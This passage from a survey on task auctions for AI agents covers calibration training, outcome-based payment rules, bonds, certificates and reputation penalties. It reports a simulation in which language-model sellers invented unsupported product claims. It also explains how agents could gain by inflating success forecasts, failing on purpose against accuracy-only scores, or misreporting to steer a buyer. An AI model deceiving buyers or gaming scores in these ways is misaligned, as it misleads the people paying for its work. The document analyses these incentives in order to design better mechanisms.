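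*Auction Design with Data-Driven Misspecifications* (Jehiel and Mierendorff, 2021) examines what bidders learn when they can see past bids and values but not the private signals behind the bids. In the model, a rival's bid adds nothing to what a bidder already knows about its own value. But the bidders' signals are correlated, so high values tend to occur with high rival bids in past data. A novice bidder therefore concludes that a rival's bid is informative about its own value. In the two-value version of the paper's second-price auction, positive correlation leads novices to bid too much after good signals and too little after bad ones.

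These novices correct for a winner's curse that doesn't exist. When they compete with experienced bidders, the object sometimes goes to a bidder who doesn't value it most. Jehiel and Mierendorff prove that when values can take at least three levels, almost no pattern of correlation allows an auction with single-number bids to avoid this. They expect similar results if only winning bids are public. A bidder that ignores the missing bids would then also overestimate its rivals' bids.

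In a task auction, the buyer should save every agent's original forecast, including the losers'. The buyer can then compare forecasts on the same basis and check whether rival bids help to predict the winner's success.

### Training agents to forecast better

The corrections so far leave the agent unchanged. Developers can also train models to give better forecasts. Common training for reasoning models rewards a correct answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with its answer and changed the reward to

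reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the model does best to state q = p, and its average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Since this rises with p, the model also has a reason to give its best answer. A logarithmic penalty lacks this property. An answer with a 50% chance would earn −0.19 on average, so the model would do better to give an answer it knows to be wrong and state 0% confidence.

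They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining several paragraphs, then tested it on those and on six other sets of questions.

| | ECE, same kind of question | AUROC, same kind | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier term | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy on the training task was almost the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. The rise in AUROC shows that the model got better at distinguishing the questions it would answer correctly from those it wouldn't, since lowering its confidence uniformly would have left AUROC at 0.50. On unfamiliar questions, the model kept most of this ability, but its average confidence was again far from its actual accuracy. A buyer could correct that gap with a modest record of the model's results.

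Damani and colleagues also used a model's confidence to choose among several of its answers. Taking the most confident answer worked less well than a confidence-weighted vote across all of them. An auction picks the most confident bid, so it may not make the best use of forecasts, even from a trained model.

This model stated its confidence after answering, which is too late for a bid. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that estimates made before solving a problem are generally less reliable than those made afterwards. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's estimates had an AUROC of 0.50 beforehand and 0.79 afterwards. Training the early estimate to match the later one might help. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs the two estimates for each problem as a basis for such training.

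*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that training raised the average correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73, with improvement for every model and dataset tested. This is a gain in discrimination, because a correlation does not measure whether confidence is too high or too low on average. But the two figures are not fully comparable, because the untrained models stated their confidence in words, while the trained models' confidence came from a simple classifier applied to their internal activity.

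An agent choosing which jobs to bid for needs to know which kinds of work it does well, and better forecasts on individual questions don't always help with that. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) compared two models across seven abilities. The larger one had better calibration and discrimination on individual questions, but its confidence ranked the seven abilities less accurately.

### Training on whole tasks

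*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) comes closest to the bidder's problem. A small language model worked through household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. At every step it chose an action and stated its chance of eventually completing the task. Training used a Brier reward, which compared these estimates with the final result. Hathidara tried four versions of this reward and a control that rewarded the model only for writing its confidence in the right format.

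The four versions reduced ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of the reduction came from learning that failure was common. The untrained agent's average confidence was 48%, although only 6% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. Training lowered the average to 8–16%.

Discrimination improved less. Over the first three steps of a task, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the control version. The agent's first estimate is the most relevant to bidding because it comes before any feedback from the simulation, and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. In a separate check, Hathidara switched off random sampling, and the untrained agent gave a first estimate of exactly 50% on all 64 tasks.

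Hathidara then separated an agent's ability to tell which tasks are hard for it from its ability to tell whether a particular attempt is going well. A single AUROC figure can mix the two. In ALFWorld, the first estimates became better at separating hard tasks from easy ones, but the agent did not become detectably better at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task. For a bidder, knowing which tasks it will fail is more useful. In a second simulation, TextWorld, the agent also became better at judging individual attempts early on.

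The training had limited practical benefit. If the ALFWorld agent attempted only the half of the tasks on which its early confidence was highest, it completed 36% of them before training and 35–36% afterwards. Early confidence was measured over the first three steps, by which time the untrained agent had already received feedback. The training may therefore mainly have let the agent make at the first step a judgement it could already make a few steps later. That would still help a bidder, which must forecast before it gets any feedback.

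Training that corrects only the average level of an agent's forecasts can also improve an auction, provided the bidders' levels differ. In the earlier case, skill has a standard deviation of 5 points and overconfidence one of 15, and an auction captures 32% of the advantage that perfect knowledge of the agents would give. If training reduced the standard deviation of overconfidence to 5 points, the auction would capture 71%, even if no agent got better at telling one task from another. But the buyer can make the same adjustment from the agents' records, much as the history card did in Fradkin and Krishnan's experiment, so training adds information that those records lack only if it makes agents better at telling tasks apart.

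Neither Damani and colleagues nor Hathidara tested trained agents bidding against each other. Hathidara found that, among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, success did not reliably rise with confidence. He recommends that a controller treat high confidence as a broad band instead of relying on the very highest values. An auction that awards each task to the highest forecast relies on those values.

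## Payment rules that charge bidders for their overestimates

A buyer without the records to correct forecasts can still choose a payment rule that makes agents pay for their overestimates. Suppose a task is worth $100 to the buyer and an agent spends $10 on each attempt. The agent estimates its chance of success at 80% but completes only 50% of such tasks.

| Payment rule | Agent receives on success | Agent receives on failure | Average profit it expects | Average profit it makes |
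|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee of $12.50 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| $12.50 on success only | $12.50 | $0 | $0 | −$3.75 |
| Second-price rule tied to the outcome | $40 | −$60 | $10 | −$20 |

Under the fixed fee, the agent could claim to be certain of success and lose nothing. Under success-contingent payment, it bids $12.50, its break-even price at an 80% chance of success, and the overestimate costs it $3.75 per attempt. The overestimate costs it much more under the third rule, which can leave the winner owing the buyer money.

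### Why payment on success is not enough

Success-contingent payment penalises an agent for asking too low a price, but not for exaggerating a forecast stated alongside the price. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with agents whose attempts cost nothing. The buyer asks each agent for its chance of success, picks the agent with the highest figure and pays it a fixed sum if the task succeeds. Every agent then does best to claim 100%, because the claim improves its chance of winning and never reduces its pay.

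If the buyer ignores the stated forecasts and takes the lowest price, it favours agents that are cheap and unreliable. Suppose one agent spends $10 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while another spends $1 and succeeds 30% of the time. Their break-even prices are $12.50 and $3.33, so the second agent wins. Its attempts produce an average surplus (the value of completed work minus running costs) of $29, compared with $70 for the first agent. To choose well, the buyer has to consider reliability, so it needs a reason to believe the agents' forecasts.

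### A second-price rule tied to the outcome

The standard second-price approach pays the winner the amount by which its presence raises everyone else's expected gains. This works when agents differ only in cost, but it fails when they also differ in reliability, because the winner can then raise its pay by claiming a higher success rate. Suppose attempts are free, the task is worth $100, and two agents claim success rates of 90% and 70%. The winner would receive $100 × (0.9 − 0.7) = $20. If it claimed 100%, it would receive $30.

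Porter and colleagues replace the winner's claimed chance with what actually happens. The winner receives

payment = V × outcome − S,

where V is the value of the task, the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and S is the highest expected surplus that any other agent has offered. An agent that claims a chance p and a cost c offers a surplus of p × V − c. If no other agent offers a positive surplus, S is zero.

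In the opening example, the runner-up offers a surplus of $60. The winner therefore receives $40 if it succeeds and owes $60 if it fails. A winner with a true chance of 80% makes 0.8 × $40 − 0.2 × $60 − $10 = $10 on average. A winner that forecasts 80% but has a true chance of 50% loses $20 on average.

As in an ordinary second-price auction, truthful bidding is optimal because an agent's claims don't affect what it receives if it wins. A winner with a true chance p of success and a true cost c makes (p × V − c) − S on average, which is its true surplus minus the runner-up's offer. This is positive exactly when its true surplus is higher than that offer, so any extra tasks an agent wins by exaggerating lose it money on average.

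If the runner-up's offer was accurate, the $20 loss equals the value destroyed by the winner's overconfidence. The winner's true surplus is 0.5 × $100 − $10 = $40, and it displaced an agent that offered $60. The buyer keeps $60 whether the winner succeeds or fails. On success it gets a task worth $100 and pays $40, and on failure it gets no value from the task but collects $60.

The possible losses are large compared with the average profit. In an example from Porter and colleagues, the task is worth 210, and the winner has a cost of 60 and a 90% chance of success. The runner-up offers a surplus of 110. The winner gains 40 if it succeeds and loses 170 if it fails, for an average profit of 19. The researchers write that they don't know how to minimise this risk for the agents.

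### Honest mistakes

Like the ordinary second-price rule, the outcome-based rule doesn't correct errors in an agent's estimate. An agent that believes its 80% forecast pays the same as one that reports 80% dishonestly.

If many bidders are overconfident, the charge can exceed the harm, because the runner-up's offer is inflated too. In the earlier example with five bidders, the winner forecasts that it will complete about 78% of tasks but completes about 52%, and the runner-up forecasts about 68%. If a task is worth $10 and each attempt costs $4, the buyer keeps the runner-up's claimed surplus, which averages $2.78 per task, although the work produces a surplus of only $1.18. The winner's owner loses the difference, $1.60 per task.

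A buyer might like this arrangement, but the owners won't keep paying for it. They can stop bidding or, more usefully, lower their agents' forecasts before submitting them. An owner can correct forecasts using past results just as a buyer can, and may also have private records of work for other buyers. The payment rule gives the owner a reason to make these corrections.

The buyer is also left with an unfinished task. A $60 payment compensates it only if $100 was the full value of success. If the failed patch also deletes customer data, or if the deadline passes and no other agent can help, the winner pays nothing extra under the rule as described.

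### When several agents make one product

Porter and colleagues prove that the rule works for any number of separate tasks whose values add up. The rule becomes harder to use when the buyer needs several tasks together. Suppose two tasks are worth $3 together and nothing separately, and each can be done by only one agent, a different one for each task, at no cost. If either agent is missing, the whole $3 is lost, so the rule pays each of them $3. The buyer therefore pays $6 for work worth $3. The researchers prove that, when tasks depend on each other like this, no rule can always keep the buyer from overpaying while also making truthful reporting each agent's best choice whatever the others do, choosing the best agents, and ensuring that honest agents don't lose money on average.

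In a chain of tasks, like the steps into which Agora splits a question, one agent may never get to start because an earlier one failed. In one of Porter and colleagues' examples, the second agent in a chain gains 18 if the whole chain succeeds and owes 2 otherwise. If the first agent claims a 50% chance of success but always fails, the second owes 2 every time without attempting its task. It would do better to misreport its own ability so that the buyer chooses another chain. Truthful reporting is therefore the best policy only for an agent whose partners also report their true chances, which an overconfident partner doesn't do even if it is sincere.

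### Difficulty that all bidders share

The proof of truthfulness assumes that each agent knows its own chance of success and that rival bids contain no further information about it. These assumptions fail when the same hidden difficulty affects every bidder. In the earlier example with hidden complications, a 70% forecast is accurate over all the tasks an agent inspects, but with five bidders, the winner completes only 55% of the tasks it wins with that forecast.

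Suppose these tasks are worth $10 each, each attempt costs $4, and the agents bid their honest forecasts under the outcome-based rule. The winner then loses about 76 cents per task on average. To avoid this loss, a careful agent would have to bid less than its forecast, so the rule no longer rewards honest bidding.

*Countering the winner's curse* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2018) studies which auction is best in a common-value setting. In the task example, how the buyer picks the winner matters a great deal. The table shows the average surplus per task under three ways of using the same five agents.

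| Award rule | Share of tasks awarded | Average surplus per task |
|---|---|---|
| Award to any agent that forecasts 70% | 88% | $1.35 |
| Draw one agent at random and award only if it forecasts 70% | 50% | $1.50 |
| Award only if at least three of the five forecast 70% | 50% | $2.09 |

The random draw beats the auction because being drawn gives an agent no information about the task. The chosen agent's 70% forecast is therefore correct, and it can safely ask for $5.71 on success instead of the $7.22 that a careful bidder in the five-agent auction needs. Asking all five agents for their forecasts and refusing tasks that most of them doubt is better still.

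To combine the reports, though, the buyer must give even the agents that don't get the work a reason to report honestly. One way is to leave each agent with the task's realised surplus, minus the surplus the buyer would have expected from the other four reports alone. An agent then gains only to the extent that its own report improves the decision. In this example, each agent gains about 11 cents per task, and the buyer keeps about $1.56 of the $2.09.

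The risk is large compared with that gain. If all five agents see no complication and the attempt still fails, each ends up $8.90 worse off. The scheme also requires the buyer to know how the reports relate to each other. A buyer that treats reports from agents with the same base model as independent will calculate the wrong payments.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

A buyer can also reward forecasts directly with a proper scoring rule, which sets a payment based on the forecast and the later outcome. Forecasters earn the most on average when they state their true beliefs. Using the Brier score, for example, the buyer could pay $1 minus the squared gap between forecast and outcome.

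The outcome-based auction is closely related. Suppose attempts cost nothing and the best rival's claim is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. An agent with a true chance p that claims q wins whenever the rival claims less than q. Adding up its profits over all those cases gives

average profit = V × (p × q − q²/2) = (V/2) × (p² − (q − p)²).

The agent's error therefore costs it (V/2) × (q − p)², which is a Brier penalty. For a task worth $100, claiming an 80% chance of success when the true chance is 50% costs the agent an average of $4.50 per auction entered. Competition can thus penalize forecast errors as a scoring rule would, without a separate payment for forecasts.

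If a separate score rewarded an agent only for accuracy, the agent could forecast a 0% chance of success, fail on purpose and collect the full reward. The auction's outcome-based rule avoids this problem because success is worth V more to the winner than failure. Porter and colleagues note that many of their positive results therefore also hold when agents can fail deliberately.

Scoring also becomes harder when forecasts determine which outcomes the buyer sees. Suppose an adviser forecasts two agents' chances of success, and the buyer uses the agent with the higher forecast and scores only that forecast. The adviser believes that agent A has a 60% chance of succeeding and agent B has a 5% chance. If it reports honestly, the buyer picks A and the adviser earns 76 cents on average, because A's result is hard to predict. If it says that A has no chance, the buyer picks B and the adviser earns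 95 cents on average, because B's failure is easier to predict.

With a single adviser, the buyer can fix this by adding a reward for success, as Damani and colleagues did in training. An honest forecast then earns p² on average, or 36 cents for A and a quarter of a cent for B, so the adviser earns more when the buyer chooses the better agent.

The fix doesn't work when several advisers revise a shared forecast and earn money for improving it. Suppose the shared forecast is 70% for A and 50% for B, and the next adviser knows that the true chances are 70% and 60%. Honest reporting earns it nothing, since the buyer will choose A and A's forecast needs no improvement. But if it corrects B to 60% and falsely lowers A to 59%, the buyer chooses B, pays for the correction, and never tests the false claim about A.

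A known remedy is to give every agent some chance of getting the task and to divide each payment by that chance. An agent chosen 2% of the time has its score multiplied by 50, so on average the adviser's pay no longer depends on which agent the buyer is likely to choose. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, note that researchers have proved that markets built on scoring rules can reward honest forecasts even when those forecasts guide a decision. However, the buyer must sometimes give work to an agent it expects to do worse, and when it chooses an unlikely agent, the adviser gains or loses a large amount.

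### Bidders who cannot pay

All the outcome-based calculations assume that a failed winner can pay what it owes. But many winners have limited liability, which means their losses are capped because they have no more money or can walk away. Under the outcome-based rule, this cap encourages bidders to gamble.

Suppose the agent with a 50% chance of success and a cost of $10 again faces a runner-up that offers a surplus of $60, but now knows its true chance and has no money beyond the $10 it spends on computing. It receives $40 if it succeeds and pays nothing if it fails, so it profits from exaggerating its chance, making $10 on average instead of losing $20. The buyer gets $60 half the time and nothing otherwise.

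Such an agent would keep bidding until the runner-up's offer reached $80, because a payment of $20 on success would still cover its costs. A reliable agent with an 80% chance of success and plenty of money would stop at $70, its true surplus. In general, a penniless agent stops at V − c/p, its true surplus divided by p, so the least reliable agents gain most from exaggerating. The auction now ranks agents by c/p, their break-even price when they are paid only on success. A buyer who can't collect the fine is therefore left with the weaker rule of paying only on success.

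Putting an agent's money at stake restores its incentive not to exaggerate. In this example, each dollar that the unreliable agent can lose lowers its stopping point by a dollar, until the stopping point reaches the agent's true surplus of $40. The unreliable agent ties with the reliable one when it has $10 at stake, and it has no reason to exaggerate when it has $40 at stake.

*Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts* (Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk, 2003) analyses the same problem for construction firms that bid in a second-price auction. All firms face the same uncertain cost and know the odds, so none is overconfident. They differ only in their assets. Suppose a job is equally likely to cost $4 or $16. A firm with at least $6 in assets bids $10, the average cost. A firm with no assets bids $4, because it will go bankrupt if the job is expensive. For firms with assets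 between $0 and $6, each extra dollar of assets raises the bid by a dollar.

An insolvent firm therefore wins whenever one bids, and this becomes more likely as the number of bidders grows. If 20% of potential bidders are insolvent, the chance that at least one bidder is insolvent is 67% with five bidders and 89% with ten. Calveras and colleagues caution that extra bidders can still help in practice, because real firms differ in efficiency and a newcomer may have lower costs.

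These bids look the same to a buyer as overconfident ones, but shrinkage and better self-knowledge won't change them. Larger fines can make matters worse. Suppose an agent with an 80% chance of success and a $10 cost competes on price with a penniless agent that has a 60% chance and the same cost. Without a fine, their break-even prices are $12.50 and $16.67, and the better agent wins. A $20 fine for failure raises the first price to $17.50 but leaves the second unchanged, because the penniless agent can't pay it, so the worse agent wins. Ganuza calls a similar effect in procurement the "liability curse", where tougher liability rules help firms with less capital and lower efficiency.

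### The C-block auction

One example is the 1996 sale of a block of radio licences, known as the C-block, by the US communications regulator, the FCC. Zheng (2001) reports in *High Bids and Broke Winners* that the FCC let winners pay over ten years at a below-market interest rate. Winning bids totalled $10.2 billion, and the price per consumer was almost three times that in earlier sales of similar licences. Few winners paid, and many declared bankruptcy. The FCC auctioned the returned licences in 1999 and raised only about $400 million.

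In Zheng's model, the poorest bidders can make the highest bids. The object for sale turns out to be worth either a known amount or nothing. The winner learns which, then either pays its bid or defaults and loses its whole budget. When borrowing is expensive, bidders with large budgets win. When borrowing is cheap enough, bidders with small budgets win, because the size of the bid matters less to bidders than what they would lose by defaulting, and poor bidders have little to lose. The result also holds for second-price auctions.

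The C-block winners may also have been too optimistic about a new industry, and we can't tell optimism from gambling on the basis of this episode alone. It does show how hard it can be to recover from a default. Bankruptcy courts tied up most of the defaulted licences. According to *Bidding into the Red*, the FCC resold them in 2001, but the Supreme Court ruled that the repossession had broken bankruptcy law. The FCC recovered some of the licences in a settlement and sold them again in 2005.

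Zheng proves that a seller can sometimes profit from lending below the market rate, because it encourages poorer bidders and pushes richer ones to bid more. The seller loses if the rate falls so low that the poorest bidder wins. A task platform that advances computing credit to agents would face a similar choice. Zheng's model excludes bidders that hide assets or bid through a subsidiary, but an agent's owner might find it easy to register a separate company or account with almost no assets.

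### Bonds

With a surety bond, a specialised company protects the buyer against a bidder that can't pay by guaranteeing the work up to a fixed amount. If the contractor fails, the guarantor either helps to finish the job or pays the buyer. Before issuing the bond, the guarantor inspects the contractor's finances, and it charges weaker firms more. The buyer therefore gets a second opinion on the contractor from a company that loses money if it is wrong.

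In Calveras and colleagues' model, a large enough bond removes the advantage of insolvent firms. The bond must be at least k/(1 − q), where q is the chance of a bad cost surprise and k is how far costs then exceed their average. For the job that costs $4 or $16, q is 0.5 and k is $6, so the bond must be at least $12. For a job that costs $8 or $12, a bond of $4 is enough.

The average cost is $10 in both cases, so the bond should depend on the job's uncertainty rather than its price. US federal construction contracts usually require a performance bond equal to 100% of the price. By this formula, a bond of that size is too small for the first job and too large for the second. An unnecessarily large bond raises the buyer's price, because guarantors must set aside money to back it and bidders pass on the expense. *Surety Guarantees*, in the trade magazine ENR, reports that bond requirements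 on very large projects have priced out potential bidders, and that some states have cut the required cover to a quarter or a third of the project's cost.

A deposit of the bidder's own money is a weaker substitute. Calveras and colleagues make this point about letters of credit, for which a bank requires the contractor to pledge specific assets. The pledge excludes bidders that can't afford it. But the bank takes no risk, so it has no reason to examine the contractor, and firms that tie up their assets are more exposed to bankruptcy. A stake that an agent locks up on a blockchain marketplace is similar.

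For AI agents, the guarantor would need to estimate how often an agent fails on a given kind of task. The buyer has the same problem, but a guarantor that covers thousands of tasks can collect better records than a buyer that awards ten. If the guarantor bases premiums on expected losses, an overconfident agent's price will include a higher premium before the buyer awards the task.

### Smaller stakes through verified costs

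Porter and colleagues offer another way to limit losses when the buyer can verify what an attempt cost. The buyer reimburses the actual cost and gives every participating agent a small share of the realised surplus. For a task worth $100 that costs $10 to attempt, each agent with a 5% share gains $4.50 if the task succeeds and loses 50 cents if it fails.

Suppose the agent with a 50% chance of success wins by claiming 80%, displacing an agent whose true surplus is $60. The winner's share averages $2, but it would have received $3 if the better agent had done the work. Its mistake therefore costs it $1, which is 5% of the $20 in value lost. The buyer and the other agents bear the rest. Smaller shares protect the agents and leave more of the surplus to the buyer, but they weaken the incentive to forecast accurately.

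Running costs may be easier to verify for AI agents than for builders, since providers bill for computing by the token. Reimbursement would also protect agents from their very poor forecasts of token use. The buyer would then bear the overruns and would need a spending limit for each attempt.

### Bankruptcy as a filter

If agents must pay their losses out of their own accounts, the overconfident ones should eventually run out of money. How quickly they run out depends on the payment rule. Under success-contingent payment, the agent that loses $3.75 per attempt would take about 27 attempts to use up $100. Until then, the buyer would get its work at too low a price.

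The outcome-based rule works faster but less accurately. In the opening example, a winner gains $30 after costs if it succeeds and loses $70 if it fails. An agent that starts with $100 and fails its first task has $30 left, too little to cover another failure. After one task, the rule therefore removes half of the overconfident agents, which have a 50% chance of success, but also a fifth of the accurate agents, which have an 80% chance. If each agent started with $1,000, accurate agents would almost never run out, but overconfident ones would take nearly 50 tasks on average to do so.

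The filter fails if a bankrupt agent can return under a new name with fresh credit. Calveras and colleagues say abnormally low bids are a particular problem in construction because firms there can easily close and reopen. Copying a software agent is even easier. Bankruptcy therefore removes overbidders only if entry requires money that the owner can lose, or if the platform can recognise a returning agent. A company that runs all the agents itself can recognise them and retire any model whose internal account is empty, but by then the company has already borne the losses from that model's failures.

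### Whether language models bid truthfully

A rule that makes truthful bidding optimal helps only if bidders then bid truthfully. *Engineering Simplicity* (September 2026 version) tests whether language models do so in ordinary second-price auctions. Three copies of a model bid to buy an item. Each copy has a private value for the item between $0 and $49 and does best by bidding exactly that value.

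Four older models bid too little on average, whereas people in such experiments usually bid too much. Average bids were below value by $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, $1.60 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, $3.30 for GPT-4o and $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B. The most common written plan was to bid just below the value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o's plans included this about equally often under first-, second- and third-price rules, so its use of the strategy apparently didn't depend on the payment rule.

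The equivalent habit in a task auction would be to ask for more than the work costs. That could partly offset an overconfident forecast, but the buyer couldn't tell by how much.

Changing the format helped all four models. In the second version, the price rose in 50-cent steps and each bidder only had to choose whether to stay or leave. The average shortfall dropped to between $0.10 and $1.20, and Gemma's dropped from $5.30 to $0.30. Models that didn't state the rule "stay while the price is below my value" still left at about the right price.

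Explanations also helped within the sealed-bid format. A short note explaining that the bid determines whether you win, not what you pay, reduced the average error in either direction from $3.20 to $1.95. Explaining what happens after winning and after losing reduced it to $1.29. The evidence for these two improvements is weaker than for the change of format, because neither was statistically significant in a stricter test that treated each model as a single observation.

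Newer models had little left to improve. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of only 3 cents under the standard description, and many of their plans included a correct argument for truthful bidding. But two of them did worse when the researchers described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids. Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70, and it had often calculated the bid that would have been correct in a first-price auction. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose to $2.24, and the two GPT models were unaffected.

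For a buyer, this means a change to the instructions can alter who wins even though the payment rule stays the same. The outcome-based rule is harder to describe than a second-price auction, since the winner may owe money and its payment depends on both a rival's offer and its own success. The experiments didn't test such a rule, and they gave every bidder its exact value, so a truthful bid required no self-forecast. A model could bid truthfully in all of them and still sincerely report an 80% chance of success on tasks it completes half the time.

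The rising-price format could be adapted to the outcome-based rule. The buyer would name a surplus S and ask each agent whether it would accept a contract that pays V − S on success and charges S on failure. The buyer would raise S until only one agent still accepted. Each agent would accept or reject a specific contract instead of stating a probability, though it would still need a good idea of its own chances to choose well.

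## Tests, track records and outside judges

A payment rule can make honest reporting an agent's best policy, but an agent that overestimates its performance will still submit an inflated forecast. The buyer can also look for evidence that doesn't come from the bidder, by testing agents, checking their past work or having other models judge the agents' plans.

### Listings without reliability figures

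Agents can find each other through public listings. Two common formats, the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, describe what an agent does and how to send it a request. In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, Mittal (2026) points out that neither has a field for how often the agent succeeds, what evidence supports that figure or when it goes out of date. A provider that tests its agent thoroughly therefore publishes the same kind of listing as one that doesn't.

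In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described how bad used cars, called lemons, can drive good ones out of the market when buyers can't tell them apart. The same can happen with agents. Suppose a careful agent's work is worth $8 to buyers and costs $6.50 to produce, while a careless agent's is worth $4 and costs $3. If half the agents are careful and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most $6, the average value. Careful agents would lose 50 cents per job at that price, so they leave. Only careless agents remain, and the price falls to $4.

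This problem differs from the winner's curse, in which the bidder itself is mistaken. In a lemons market, the seller knows how good its product is and the buyer doesn't. A market for AI agents can have both problems, because an owner may knowingly exaggerate an agent's performance, and a language model's own forecast may be too high by mistake.

### Certificates from tests

Mittal proposes adding measured success rates to listings. A listing might state that an agent summarises a type of legal clause correctly 91% of the time on a named benchmark, and that its accuracy drops on documents longer than 8,000 tokens. The result would apply to one version of the agent's model and expire after 30 days. Without such limits, a provider could switch to a cheaper model and keep advertising the old result.

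A buyer can check an agent's claim about its performance by giving it a task whose answer the buyer already knows. Having every buyer do this would be wasteful, so an outside evaluator can run the test once and publish a signed record. If the questions and random settings are public, anyone can repeat the test and expose an evaluator that made up its results.

Certificates separate reliable providers from unreliable ones only if faking reliability costs more than it gains. Let g be the extra profit a provider makes when buyers believe it is reliable. In Mittal's model, a certificate costs a reliable provider h and costs an unreliable one c more than that. The certificate works when

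h ≤ g < h + c.

The left side means that reliable providers find the certificate worth buying, and the right side means that unreliable ones don't.

Suppose a certification test requires an agent to solve at least eight of ten tasks. Each task costs $4 to attempt, so a test costs $40, and providers can retake it as often as they like. An agent that succeeds on 92% of tasks passes 96% of the tests, so a certificate costs its provider about $42 on average. An agent that succeeds on 55% of tasks passes 10% of the tests, so its provider spends about $400. If a certificate adds $1 to the profit on each job, reliable providers will pay for one that covers at least 42 jobs, while unreliable providers will pay only if it covers more than about 400. Having certificates expire after a number of jobs between those limits therefore keeps unreliable providers out. Publishing failed tests as well would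 make it harder to succeed by retaking them.

Mittal's paper is theoretical. Its simulation uses assumed success rates of 55% and 92% rather than real agents, and the simulated market behaves as the theory predicts. The model also assumes that providers know whether they are reliable, although the paper stresses that language models can be sincerely wrong about this. The cost of a certificate won't deter an owner who wrongly expects an agent to pass, but the test still helps because most such agents will fail it.

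Checking an evaluator's work also conflicts with keeping its questions secret. Anyone can repeat a public test, but developers may have trained their models on the answers. A private test avoids that, but the buyer then has to trust the evaluator. Mittal acknowledges that certificates are less convincing when test sets are private, and that repeating a test won't show whether the evaluator chose questions that favour one agent.

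### Penalties based on complaints

A platform can lower an agent's reputation when customers complain, instead of testing the agent beforehand. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a marketplace where four language models wrote listings for products from real brand catalogues. Each seller saw its rivals' listings and some of the product's true attributes, and could add its own claims. Even when sellers were told to be honest, 63–80% of the claims they added under competitive pressure had no support in the product's full record. This figure is a share of added claims, although the abstract refers to a majority of listings.

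None of the six wordings of the instruction solved the problem. The most effective one warned that false claims would damage the seller's reputation. When sellers had orders to win at all costs, this warning reduced the unsupported share to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it stayed above 70% for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Models acting as buyers also favored false claims. Given a choice between an honest listing and the same listing with one invented feature, they chose the one with the invented feature at least 80% of the time.

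The platform in the simulation can't check the claims, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues therefore reduce a seller's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

penalty = k × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where k sets the overall severity, D is the seller's complaint rate and τ is a threshold slightly above the rate of mistaken complaints. With 5% of satisfied buyers complaining by mistake, τ was about 7.5%. The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty heavier for sellers with good reputations, on the assumption that buyers trust them more and are less likely to notice a false claim.

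Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89–96% under five other penalties. Dishonest sellers lost sales as their reputation fell, which protected buyers. But the penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. They became more honest only if, after their score dropped, they received a short note suggesting that they reconsider what might have caused the drop. When the note stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run, the unsupported share fell by about 60 points for the two open models and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A neutral note at the same moments had almost no effect.

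On a real marketplace, the platform could impose the penalty, but the seller's owner would decide whether to include such a note in the prompt. An owner who wants to protect the agent's reputation would have a reason to include it.

An inflated forecast also differs from a false product claim because a jacket is either waterproof or not, while an agent that accurately forecasts a 70% chance of success should fail 30% of the time. Penalizing every failure would punish agents that take difficult tasks and are honest about the difficulty. The platform should instead compare forecasts with results over many tasks. Out of 50 tasks forecast at 70%, an accurate agent completes 35 on average, give or take about three, while an agent with a true success rate of 50% completes about 25. The platform can detect a gap that large fairly quickly, but it would need several hundred tasks to detect a gap of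 five points.

### Records that an owner can abandon

A bad record has little effect if the agent's owner can start again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes two proposed standards for the Ethereum blockchain that give agents public identities and records.

ERC-8004, proposed in August 2025, defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a token that records the blockchain address controlling it and links to a description of the agent's services. Clients post feedback in the reputation registry, and each marketplace decides how to combine it into a score. The validation registry holds additional evidence, so it could store the kind of test certificate that Mittal proposes. ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, covers payment for individual jobs. The client deposits the money, the provider submits its work, and an evaluator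 decides whether the provider gets paid or the client gets a refund.

These standards make an agent's history visible, but they don't connect it to a person or company that buyers can hold responsible. An owner can abandon one token and register another. Gatta and colleagues analyse when it is profitable to take customers' money and then abandon a token. A good reputation brings in future business, which the owner loses by cheating, but it also leads customers to entrust the agent with more money.

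In one of their numerical examples, with dollar amounts added, an agent handles $1,000 per period, charges a 6% fee and could steal 70% of the money. Its owner values income in the next period at 90% of the same income now. Permanent honesty is then worth $60 / (1 − 0.9) = $600, while stealing yields $700. If restarting costs $50, and we ignore earnings after the restart, theft is more profitable than honesty only for agents that handle more than $500 per period, and its advantage grows with the amount handled.

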